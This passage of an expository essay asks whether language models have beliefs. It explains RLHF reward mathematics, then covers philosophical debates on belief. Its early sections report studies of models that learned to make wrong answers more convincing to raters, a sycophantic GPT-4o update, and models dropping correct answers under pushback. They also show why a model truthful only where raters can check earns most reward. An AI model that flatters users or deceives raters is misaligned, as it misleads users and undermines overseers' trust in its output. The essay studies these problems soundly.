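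### From ratings to a reward

People can notice much that a checking program misses. A human rater would mark down both the penguin and the five numbers. To use such judgements in training, developers usually turn them into a reward with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score $r$ and relates the scores to the chance that a rater prefers reply $A$ to reply $B$:

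$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Suppose 65% of raters prefer a reply that praises the user's business plan to one that points out a flaw in it. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.65/0.35)$, or 0.62. If raters split evenly, the gap is 0. The warm and brusque replies to the wedding question scored 2.1 and 0.3, a gap of 1.8, so the reward model predicts that about 86% of raters would prefer the warm one.

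Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Pretraining uses the same kind of objective, but with words instead of preferences. The formula includes how often people preferred a reply but not why, so a reward model can end up rewarding formality instead of kindness.

In reinforcement learning, developers usually combine this reward with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, with a strength $\beta$. If training fully optimises the combination, the odds between two replies change like this:

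$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model praises and criticises the plan equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.2 (an invented but plausible value). The odds of praise become $e^{0.62/0.2}$, about 22 to 1, so the model praises the plan 96% of the time, although only 65% of raters preferred praise. Real training stops short of the optimum and the reward model is imperfect, but a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model in this way.

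Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same formula but trains the chat model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

### Replies that raters cannot tell apart

A model that writes what the evidence supports can get the same reward as one that writes whatever raters like. If a user asks whether 17 is prime, both models say that it is, and raters, who see only the text, reward them equally. If a user asks how two drugs interact, the models might give different answers, but raters with no knowledge of pharmacology could split evenly between them. The two answers would then earn the same reward on average, and training would not favour the true one.

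It gets worse if raters prefer the false answer when they can't check it. Suppose that on 80% of prompts raters can spot a pleasing falsehood, and 80% of them then choose the true reply, for a gap of 1.39. On the other 20% of prompts they can't spot it, and 65% choose the pleasing reply, for a gap of 0.62. Setting the less popular reply to zero each time gives these rewards:

| Model | Raters can check | Raters can't check | Average |
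|---|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | 1.39 | 0 | 1.11 |
| Always pleasing | 0 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Truthful only where raters can check | 1.39 | 0.62 | 1.23 |

The always truthful model earns much more reward than the constant flatterer, so ratings do not reward only flattery. But the model that is truthful only when raters could detect a falsehood earns the most. If raters were evenly split on the remaining 20% of prompts, that model and the always truthful one would tie at 1.11.

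We can tell from these numbers which model would get the most reward, but not which one training would produce. A selectively truthful model has to distinguish questions that raters can check from questions that they can't, so plain truthfulness may be easier to learn. The average reward can't show which of the two a model has learned, especially since the gap between 1.11 and 1.23 would be easy to miss among thousands of noisy ratings.

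### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The clearest experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models of 7 billion parameters and measured whether each answer was correct, whether a person judged it correct, and what reward it got in training.

In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters experienced in this kind of reading had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts. For the reading task, they used two reward models trained on human judgements, one of them on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. For programming,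 they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people mostly ran a few simple tests.

| Set-up | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
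| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the set-ups. In the first, the raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and kept its arguments consistent, while the original model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests people thought to write. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people much less often, so the problem was the choice of reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

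These are small, old models, and raters with more time would surely catch more errors. The experiment also doesn't show that the models intended to deceive anyone. Training made the models produce more arguments like the ones people had accepted, which can lead to misleading arguments whether or not a model represents what the raters will think. Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended sophistry", where "unintended" refers to the developers' intentions rather than the models'.

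### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

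The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company calls this explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings-based reward.

Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked fine. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with other users'. But some of the in-house testers who spend time talking to each new model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They mostly talked about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than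 the testers' concerns and released the new version.

An A/B test that measures whether users like a model can't show whether they like it for a bad reason, so the favourable result partly reflected the model's sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's developer forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes, citing OpenAI's documentation, that the later GPT-5 training included a reward aimed specifically at reducing sycophancy.

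### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy continued after that update. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with its default behaviour and with three sets of written instructions. One set made it "objective", putting accuracy ahead of agreement, and the other two made it mildly or strongly sycophantic. Then 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions.

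| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after repeated pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two columns use different sets of questions, so figures can only be compared within a column. All four versions had about the same level of knowledge, but they differed enormously in how often they kept a correct answer under pressure. When a user mentioned liking an argument, poem or piece of maths, the default version's feedback became more favourable in 95% of the cases where a judge could see a difference.

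The people who talked to the objective version gave it lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than any other version got from its users. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 on a five-point scale, against 4.41 for the default. It also got lower ratings for trust than the default, although it was the most reliable under pressure. Training a model with a reward built from these ratings would make it less like the objective version.

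Naveed and Fain's results don't quite prove that people prefer flattery to accuracy. The objective version of the model may have been colder as well as franker, and they can't separate the two effects. They also measured accuracy and ratings on different tasks, and the strongly sycophantic version did not get higher ratings than the default. Raters may only dislike being contradicted in a certain tone, so a tactful and accurate model could do well on both measures.

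Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that some sycophancy arises before models are trained on human ratings. They compared 13 versions of open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the end of pretraining to release. Models fresh from pretraining, whose replies no one had rated, already shifted towards an answer that the prompt endorsed, and shifted further for a professor's endorsement than for an unreliable stranger's. Deferring to a professor is often sensible, so the shift isn't a fault in itself.

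By contrast, pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every later version gave them up more often. Ratings can't be the whole cause of this either. Tülu 3 models gave up correct answers most often after training on example replies, and the preference training that followed reduced the problem. In OLMo 2 models, the problem grew at every stage.

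Yao and colleagues also show that the usual measure of sycophancy, how often a model changes its answer, depends on both how strongly the model favoured the correct answer and how far the user's suggestion shifts it. Suppose the correct answer leads a wrong one by 1 on the log-odds scale, which makes it 2.7 times as probable. A suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 2 towards the wrong answer would change the model's answer, but the same shift would not if the lead were 5. Post-training made the leads two to twenty times larger, so released models changed their answers less often than pretrained ones when the suggestion was in the original prompt, even though the suggestion shifted the log-odds at least as much in most of them.

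Those leads did little to stop the models from changing their answers in conversation. When the prompt included "I think the answer is B" and B was wrong, the later models switched to B on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly. When the same sentence came after they had answered, they switched on 61% to 100%. Several gave up their firmest answers nearly as readily as their least firm ones. The exception was the released version of Qwen2.5, which usually kept its firmest answers, so later training doesn't have to produce this weakness. The tests used single-letter answers from fairly old models that did not reason first, and newer models may behave differently.

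### What ratings and the training on them can support

Ratings still carry information, because people are decent judges of many things and most requests are not set up to mislead them. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the programming experiment, raters' verdicts correlated at 0.49 with whether the program was correct, and at only 0.63 with one another's verdicts.

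How strong a rating is as evidence depends on whether the model was trained to obtain it. Before the model was trained, the raters in that experiment accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs. Assuming they accepted 80% of the correct ones, they were 2.7 times as likely to approve a correct program as a wrong one. After training, they accepted 47.9% of the wrong ones, so under the same assumption they were only 1.7 times as likely to approve a correct program. Their approval was still evidence that a program was correct, but weaker, and they would not have noticed the difference.

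The defender's better argument is that training on ratings changes the model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave in various circumstances, including many that never came up in training. GPT-4o's update changed how the model responded in conversations that no rater had read. If a company trained a model to correct users' mistakes, and the model then did so on new topics, with new users, and when the correction was unwelcome, it would be odd to say that only its score had changed.

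Such a disposition is some evidence of valuing honesty, because a model that valued honesty would have it. But so would a model that had learned to correct people only when raters approve of corrections. The ratings can't distinguish these two models if they differ only where raters can't check. Tests that keep the truth fixed and vary what would please the user might distinguish them. GPT-5.4-mini does poorly on such tests by default, so "it values frank feedback" is a bad description of the default model. Since a few sentences of instructions changed its behaviour so much, it is also unclear whether values that depend on a prompt are the model's own. The answer depends partly on how stable those values are.

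Failing the test doesn't show that the model values approval instead, because a learned habit of agreeing would produce the same replies as a desire for approval. The model could learn that habit without representing the reward, let alone wanting it. To tell the two apart, you would have to test whether the model finds new ways to get approval when agreeing stops working.

How much a disposition shows about a model's values depends on what a value is. A broad enough set of tests could show that a model values honesty if that only means being reliably disposed to behave honestly, but not if it also requires caring about the truth for the right reasons. This problem is more acute for ratings of moral advice. The size of a reward for truthful replies doesn't show whether the reward could help make some internal state a belief, because that depends on what makes a state a belief.

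Even on the more generous view, it matters where the evidence was collected. If the hospital knows only that the nurse who noticed the wrong dose reports every error when a supervisor is present, it has good reason to expect her to report any error on the next supervised shift. To find out whether she values her patients' safety, it would need to know what she does on night shifts, when nobody is checking.

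## Does the training objective decide whether a model can have beliefs?

A model's training could help determine whether it has beliefs, even if its scores are poor evidence of them. Many sceptics think the training rules out beliefs. They argue that a language model learned only to predict text, so that is all it does, and a system that only predicts text doesn't believe what it writes.

### "All it does is sequence prediction"

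*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the best-known version of this argument. In its example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple chatbot built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Shanahan thinks we are really asking BOT's language model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, even though it would be natural to say that both Bob and BOT knew the answer. The model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", by the same process, although only the first completion states a fact about the world. He concludes that the bare model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction".

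Shanahan also gives an argument that doesn't depend on how the model learned. He holds that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in response to evidence from the world. Bob could look at a map, ask a neighbour or argue the point with Alice, but the bare model can only assign probabilities to words. A model trained purely on prediction might meet this condition if someone connected it to a robot, and a model trained to be truthful could fail it.

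Shanahan doesn't think training on human ratings changes much. After it, we are asking the model which words are likely to come next out of those that raters would approve of. He suggests that ratings alone, with an astronomical number of raters and enough time, could turn a model that writes random tokens into one much like a pretrained model. He thinks the nature of the final product matters more than the process that made it. If he is right about that, the argument that a model "only learned to predict text" can't be the whole case against it having beliefs.

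Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and therefore can't have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he denied this and wished he had expressed himself more carefully. His concern is when we can use the word "belief" without caveats. He suggests that the word was originally used in situations like someone walking over to a pot, looking inside and reporting whether it is full of water. A bare model, which does nothing until someone builds a program around it, is far from that situation. In his view, the need for caution lessens gradually as we move from bare models to chatbots, then to chatbots that can see images, systems that can fetch web pages or run code, and finally robots.

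Many chat products already accept images, search the web and run code, so they are partway along this scale, although their models were first trained to predict the next token.

### Does "only predicts text" rule out beliefs?

Whatever Shanahan intended, people use the slogan to deny that models have beliefs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) calls this kind of reasoning the redescription fallacy, which is concluding that a system lacks a capacity because you can describe its workings in simpler, lower-level terms. A piano is a set of hammers hitting strings, but it can still produce harmony. To rule out a capacity, you would have to show that nothing fitting the low-level description could have it.

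Some descriptions of how a system works do rule out a capacity. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses like an adult by looking up good answers that a huge team wrote in advance for everything anyone might say to it. Most philosophers deny that this machine, now called Blockhead, is intelligent. Saying that a system looks up stored answers rules out that it works them out, but a system could predict the next token in either way. Millière and Buckner suggest treating the idea that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis, to be given up if the evidence goes against it, and they argue that models do more than look things up.

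If a model's answers can be redescribed as just word prediction, it is unclear why the redescribing should stop there. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) notes that, at a lower level, a model's computations are just arithmetic on lists of numbers. Nobody concludes from this that a model only does arithmetic, because training tuned the arithmetic to predict words. But later training tunes it again, to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning a chat model does more than predict words.

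Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare Play-Doh with WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started developing it as one, with new colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its formula has stayed largely the same, so Grzankowski and his co-authors say it is still just a water displacer. Chat models are more like Play-Doh, because developers have retrained them for their new uses. The comparison shows that a system's function can change, but not that the new function gives the system beliefs.

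Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine the related claim that we don't need beliefs to explain what a model writes, because its training on text already explains it. They say this claim holds only if the explanation from training competes with the explanation from beliefs, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is the better of the two.

The explanations are often compatible. A neuroscientist could describe everything that happened in Bob's brain when he said "Burundi", and it would still be true that he said it because he believed it. Prediction is also a very general task that contains many narrower ones. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", for example, is a small problem in logic. The training objective allows a model to learn to solve such problems by reasoning, though it doesn't guarantee that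 the model will.

There are exceptions, such as when a model writes that it is having a vivid experience. The many human reports of experience in its training text plausibly explain that sentence completely, and Grzankowski and Keeling's group accept that this explanation competes with the idea that the model is conscious.

Where the explanations compete, the one from training is simpler, but it fits right and wrong answers equally well, so you can't use it to predict which you will get. If you say instead that a model believes your meeting is on Thursday, you can predict that it will advise against a Thursday lunch and suggest travelling on Wednesday, and those predictions could turn out to be wrong.

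Some explanations that don't involve beliefs do make predictions. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report in the same paper that models kept giving that answer when people changed the riddle so that the mother died instead. People make similar slips. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. You would expect the models' mistake from a model that matched the question to a familiar riddle, but not from one that worked out the answer from the text. Next-token prediction could produce either kind of model, so you can't tell from the objective which kind you have.

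### The octopus and the telegraph

A stronger claim is that a model trained only on text cannot represent the world, however well it behaves. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended something like this in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate desert islands talk through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the speakers. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but Bender and Koller say it doesn't represent coconuts, because it has never had any way to connect the signals to the objects they refer to.

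Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that the octopus example is strongest if causal or informational contact with things is the only way to represent them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) have no firm view about the octopus in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, but they point out that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce such messages, as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see.

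Grzankowski, Keeling and their co-authors think that anyone who uses a model's training history to rule out beliefs has to show that the history is incompatible with having them, which usually requires a contested theory of the mind. Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists have such a theory.

### Belief and the standard of truth

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) assume for the sake of argument that a model's internal states can represent the world, but they deny that this is enough for belief.

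They first reject a quick argument that models do have beliefs, which is that models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something involves believing it. But a thing can carry information that someone else can use without believing it. For example, you can learn which animals passed by from tracks in the snow, even though the snow doesn't know anything.

Their own argument has roughly five steps:

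1. A belief has truth as its standard of correctness. If you believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant and you aren't, your belief is defective simply because it is false. If you only imagine that you are, nothing is wrong.
2. The standard of correctness for one of a model's internal states depends on what the state is there to do.
3. Pretraining adjusts a model so that its probabilities match the training text, so its internal states are there to help with that.
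4. A false state that improves the match is therefore doing its job, and a true state that worsens it is not.
5. The states of a purely pretrained model therefore don't have truth as their standard, and they are not beliefs.

The argument is meant to hold even if the model develops a world model, meaning an internal representation of what the text describes. A model trained only on cartoon scripts would predict them better if it represented a world in which characters who run off a cliff hang in the air until they look down. That representation would be false, but it would do what pretraining shaped it to do. Krestnikov's results with small models are consistent with this, since the models showed no preference for correct solutions over wrong ones that all followed one consistent rule.

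A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this standard doesn't apply to a pretrained model, because its training text is full of contradictions and it is doing what it should when it reproduces them. They therefore define how strongly a model believes something only after arguing that some models can have beliefs.

### How a model's states could come to answer to the truth

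The argument applies only to pretraining on ordinary text. Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways a model's states might come to be subject to a standard of truth and so become beliefs.

In further training, human raters can reward a model's replies for being true, as well as for being helpful or concise. Training then shapes the model's internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, and not only for matching text.

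A model could also have something like perception. If a camera supplies images, and the model's representations respond to them as ours respond to what we see, those representations could be right or wrong about the world. This depends on what the model responds to in the images. Shanahan points out that a model that says "dog" when shown a picture of a dog may be responding to the kennel in the background.

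Finally, developers could pretrain a model on text that they chose because it is true. Hofweber and colleagues insist that the reason for the choice matters. If developers chose the text for its truth, being true may be part of what the model's states are for, whereas if the text just happens to be true, the states are still there only to match text.

This last condition has the odd result that two identical models could differ in whether they have beliefs. If two companies trained models on the same encyclopedia, one because it was accurate and the other because it was cheap, with the same starting weights and order of training, the models would be identical. They would give the same answers for the same internal reasons, yet only the first could have beliefs. A defender can reply that functions often depend on history. On Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's view, for example, WD-40 lubricates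 well but is not a lubricant. But we usually think of beliefs as explaining what a system does, and here the supposed difference in beliefs makes no difference to what either model does.

Hofweber and colleagues themselves point out that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so training might connect a model to the raters' opinions and not to the truth. Cameras raise a similar problem because they supply only how things look. The researchers leave the problem open and note that philosophers have long had the same worry about human minds.

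The raters' mistakes alone don't seem to rule out beliefs in the model. A geography teacher marks a test according to what she believes, and her pupils still form beliefs about geography, some of them false. It is more of a problem if the raters aren't judging truth at all, like the GPT-4o users whose thumbs-up meant only that they liked a reply. What developers ask raters to judge therefore matters for this view, and "trained with human feedback" is too vague to settle whether truth is the standard for a model's states.

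### Tracking the truth in order to predict

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object that Shanahan, in his original sentence, infers how a system reaches its goal from the goal itself. A bookmaker who wants to make money may not care about the truth for its own sake, but he still needs accurate beliefs about horses to help him set the odds. A language model might likewise track what is true because that helps it predict text. They treat this as a serious possibility and propose four standards for recognising belief-like states inside a model, but they are open to finding that no model meets them.

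This is a good answer to the claim that a model can't track the truth because it only predicts. It doesn't yet answer Hofweber and colleagues, who agree that true representations often help a model predict. They deny that this usefulness makes truth the standard for those representations, just as a good memory for faces may help a waiter earn tips without becoming the standard for waiting tables well.

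Their case depends on the idea that only the final goal of training can set the standard for an internal state. Biology gives some reason to doubt that. Natural selection favoured hearts because animals with working hearts left more offspring. But a heart's function is to pump blood, and a heart that pumps badly is defective even in an animal with dozens of offspring. So a part can have its own standard, set by how it contributes to the final goal. If a state in a language model lowers the loss by being accurate, accuracy could likewise be its standard, and step 4 would be wrong about that state.

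Hofweber and colleagues could reply that hearts nearly always contribute by pumping, while a model's states contribute by fitting the text, so accuracy helps only where the text is accurate. That reply is reasonable for the goldfish myth, since training on text that repeats the myth rewards a model for predicting it. It is weaker for a state that represents where Canberra is, because that state can help predict text about flights, weather, driving times and elections, and it helps because Canberra really is there. So the answer may differ from state to state, depending on why training kept each one.

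### The comparison with evolution

Herrmann and Levinstein support their point by comparing language models with people. People are partly the product of a process that favoured reproduction, yet they track the truth, at least in some areas and some of the time.

We can test Hofweber and colleagues' argument by applying the same steps to human brains. Natural selection shaped brain states to help people reproduce. An inflated opinion of their own charm might help them do that, so this state would serve its function even though it is false. By the same reasoning, human brain states wouldn't have truth as their standard, and people wouldn't have beliefs. Since people do have beliefs, either one of the steps is wrong or evolution differs from pretraining in some way that matters.

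The two processes are alike mathematically, at least in simple cases. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber describe a learner that picks responses at random and gives more weight to those that succeed. Its probabilities then change in the same way as the shares of different types in an evolving population:

$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{\text{payoff}}{\text{average payoff}}$$

Suppose half the rabbits in a field are of a type that leaves three surviving offspring each, and the other half leave one each. The first type will make up 75% of the next generation. If a learner gives two replies equally often and their rewards are three and one, one update that follows the same rule will make it give the first reply 75% of the time. This comparison with natural selection fits reinforcement learning better than pretraining, where the program calculates directly how to change each weight.

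Mutations in evolution are random, while training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because both processes still favour some results over others, and that seems right.

A more important difference is where the feedback comes from. Someone who underestimates the width of a ravine can fall in when jumping it, whatever people have written about it. Pretraining compares a model's predictions only with text, so it rewards predicting an error that everyone repeats as much as it would a truth. Evolution therefore favored accuracy in at least some beliefs, while pretraining favors accuracy only to the extent that writers were accurate.

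Evolution also gave us ways of learning but very few particular beliefs. Nobody inherits the belief that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Hofweber and colleagues can say that we get such beliefs through perception and other capacities whose job is to be accurate, and they do suggest that perception may have this job. But natural selection gave us those capacities because they helped our ancestors reproduce. If truth can still be the standard for perception, then a means to some other goal can still have truth as its standard. They would need another reason to treat pretraining differently, and the best one available is that its feedback comes only from text.

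Evolution selects for reproductive success rather than truth, yet it produced humans, who have beliefs. So training a model on prediction doesn't make beliefs impossible. The comparison doesn't show that any language model has beliefs, because evolution also produced oak trees, which have none.

A model that developers trained to get high ratings need not want them, just as plenty of people don't want children even though natural selection favoured reproduction. If it is a mistake to assume that a model trained to predict only predicts, then the common assumption that a model trained for approval wants approval is the same mistake.

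### Teleosemantics

Hofweber and colleagues use a state's function to decide whether it is a belief. Some philosophers also use function to decide what a state is about. On this view, called teleosemantics, a state's content depends on what it was selected to do.

Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a toad, whose visual system has states that become active when something small, dark and moving passes by. Toads with these states caught more flies, so the states spread. According to the philosopher Karen Neander, the states represent small, dark, moving things because selection favoured them for responding to such things. On this view, a state can also misrepresent what it responds to, but theorists can disagree about when that happens. If a researcher flicks a pellet past the toad and the toad snaps at it, a theorist who thinks the state represents *flies* will say that the toad misrepresented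 the pellet. On Neander's account the toad made no mistake, since the pellet was small, dark and moving. So even for toads, it isn't obvious exactly what selection makes a state represent.

Goldstein and Levinstein apply this idea of function to training. The function of an arrangement of weights is whatever it does that explains why training kept it, and training keeps arrangements that lower the loss. They argue that training a model to predict the next word could select for the ability to keep track of the world, because someone who understands physics can better predict the words of a physics textbook.

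But the toad's problem arises here too, because a state might represent that Canberra is the capital of Australia, or only that "Canberra" tends to follow "the capital of Australia is". Either would lower the loss on that sentence. Williams raises a similar problem for theories on which a system represents things by having an internal structure that matches them, as a map matches a city. In rats, for example, certain brain cells become active in particular places, and the connections between these cells match the layout of the places. Williams argues that such matches are too easy to find to prove anything by themselves. A match between a model and the world might be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match between the model and something else, such as patterns in text. To count as representing the world, the system has to use the match in a way that explains its success at some task. Rats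 seem to meet this condition, since in models of how they plan routes, they use those connections to find a short path.

How we explain a language model's success depends on its task. Matching the patterns in text might explain all of its success if the task is only to produce likely words, but we have to mention the world to explain why it succeeds at giving true answers.

### Prediction, ratings and checked answers

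Different kinds of training set different tasks, so teleosemantics could give different results for each of them:

| Kind of training | Training favours states that help to | When a false state could do better |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary text | Make the next token more probable | When the text repeats a myth |
| Predicting text chosen for its truth | Make the next token more probable | When the developers missed an error |
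| Ratings for truthfulness | Produce replies that raters judge true | When raters can't spot a falsehood |
| Automatic checks of answers | Produce answers that pass | When the check has a loophole |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that training on human feedback can connect a model's internal states to the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains their reasoning. A function involving the world is hard to find in pretraining, but a rater may have to judge whether a reply is true, and training then pushes the model's output to agree with the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that this connects the states to the world, not that models know or believe anything. They also argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for such a connection.

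Training can favour something other than what the developers wanted from the ratings. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people were meant to judge which answer was correct, but training on their judgements mainly made the model's wrong answers more convincing. Truth was part of the function of the model's states if function comes from the purpose of the feedback, but much of their function was to be convincing if it comes from what the training actually favoured. Hofweber and colleagues seem to need function to come from purpose when they require developers to choose true text *by design*, whereas teleosemantics normally bases it on what was actually favoured.

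Automatic checks don't depend on raters' opinions. Many people would guess that 91 is prime, and a hurried rater might mark that answer as correct. A program that tries dividing 91 by smaller numbers will find that it is 7 × 13. If training with such a program strengthens a state that represents 91 as not prime, it does so because 91 isn't prime, whatever people think or write about it. Tests of computer code similarly base the reward on what happens when the code runs. On a teleosemantic view, this kind of training gives the best case that truth explains why a state is there.

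However, a checker that only counts words sets no standard of truth for what the model represents about the topic. If a model can earn rewards by finding the answer key, training favours doing that. And checks exist mainly for maths, code and other questions with definite answers. Training could therefore hold a model's states about prime numbers to the truth, but its states about goldfish only to what people write.

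A model trained on maths and code might have beliefs only about those subjects, just as a toad can represent its prey without representing the planets. The training might also strengthen a general mechanism for telling true from false, which the model then uses on other topics. Whether that happens depends on the model's internal workings, which we can't learn from the name of the training method.

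### What the disagreement depends on

Hardly anyone in this dispute disagrees about how pretraining works. They disagree mainly about whether a belief needs a particular kind of history.

Functionalists say it doesn't, because what makes a state a belief is its causal role, which is what produces it and how it combines with other states to produce behaviour. A functionalist could accept that beliefs ought to be true and still deny that this standard has to come from training. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues use a similar account from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, on which believing something means having an internal state with that content and the right causal powers. They suggest that a model that meets Fodor's conditions has a lean kind of belief, even if human belief involves more. On such an account, the two companies' identical models either both have beliefs or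 both lack them. Shanahan similarly remarks that the final product matters most.

If a belief does need the right history, it matters whether a state can have truth as its standard when truth is only a means to another goal. Hearts and human perception suggest that it can. In that case, the training objective doesn't rule out beliefs in all pretrained models, and we would have to find out why training kept particular states. If truth has to be part of the final goal, then purely pretrained models have no beliefs, but chat models still might, since most have had further training of some kind. Either way, the fact that ChatGPT and Claude were trained to predict text doesn't settle whether they have beliefs.

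If a model's training history is part of what makes it a believer, test scores alone can't show whether it has beliefs. Suppose that two models each answer 86% of a quiz correctly. One was trained only to predict ordinary web text, and the other was then also trained with rewards for true answers. Hofweber and colleagues would say that the second model may have beliefs and the first doesn't, even though their scores are the same. You would need the developers' training records to tell which model was which.

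## Is predictable behaviour enough for beliefs and intentions?

Anyone who thinks that beliefs depend only on behaviour can ignore the developers' training records, because two identical models would behave identically however they were trained. The best-known view of this kind is interpretationism, according to which a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and explain its behaviour as rational. If interpretationism is right, experiments can provide strong evidence about whether language models have beliefs.

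### The intentional stance and dispositions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. You treat something as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. If you see a man patting his pockets outside a locked front door, you can predict that he will soon ring the bell or look for a spare key, without knowing anything about his neurons.

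The online essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that this stance suits chat models because thinking of a model as layers of a neural network hardly helps you get a useful answer from it. Someone who regards the model's beliefs as a convenient fiction could agree. Interpretationists go further and say that being predictable from this stance is all there is to having beliefs.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025). On their account, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if you can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

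What counts as "well enough" depends partly on the alternative explanations. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that you could explain an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground, but gravity is about as simple an explanation and predicts more. You could also explain why a woman bought a coffee by describing all her cells, but it is far simpler to say that she wanted coffee and believed the shop sold it. Interpretationists therefore conclude that people, unlike apples, have desires.

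Dispositionalism is the closely related view that believing something means being disposed to act and respond in certain ways. If you believe that the ice on a pond is thin, you will tend to walk around it, warn other people and refuse a dare to cross it. You are disposed to refuse even if nobody ever dares you. A dispositionalist can check for one belief at a time, while an interpretationist has to find a set of beliefs and desires that makes the system look rational. If the list of dispositions includes *feeling* surprised when the ice holds, behaviour alone can't show that a system has all of them.

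Goldstein and Levinstein look for two things in a language model, internal representations and dispositions to act. Most of a model's dispositions concern questions that nobody has asked it, so a good test has to sample many different questions.

### Marion Starlight

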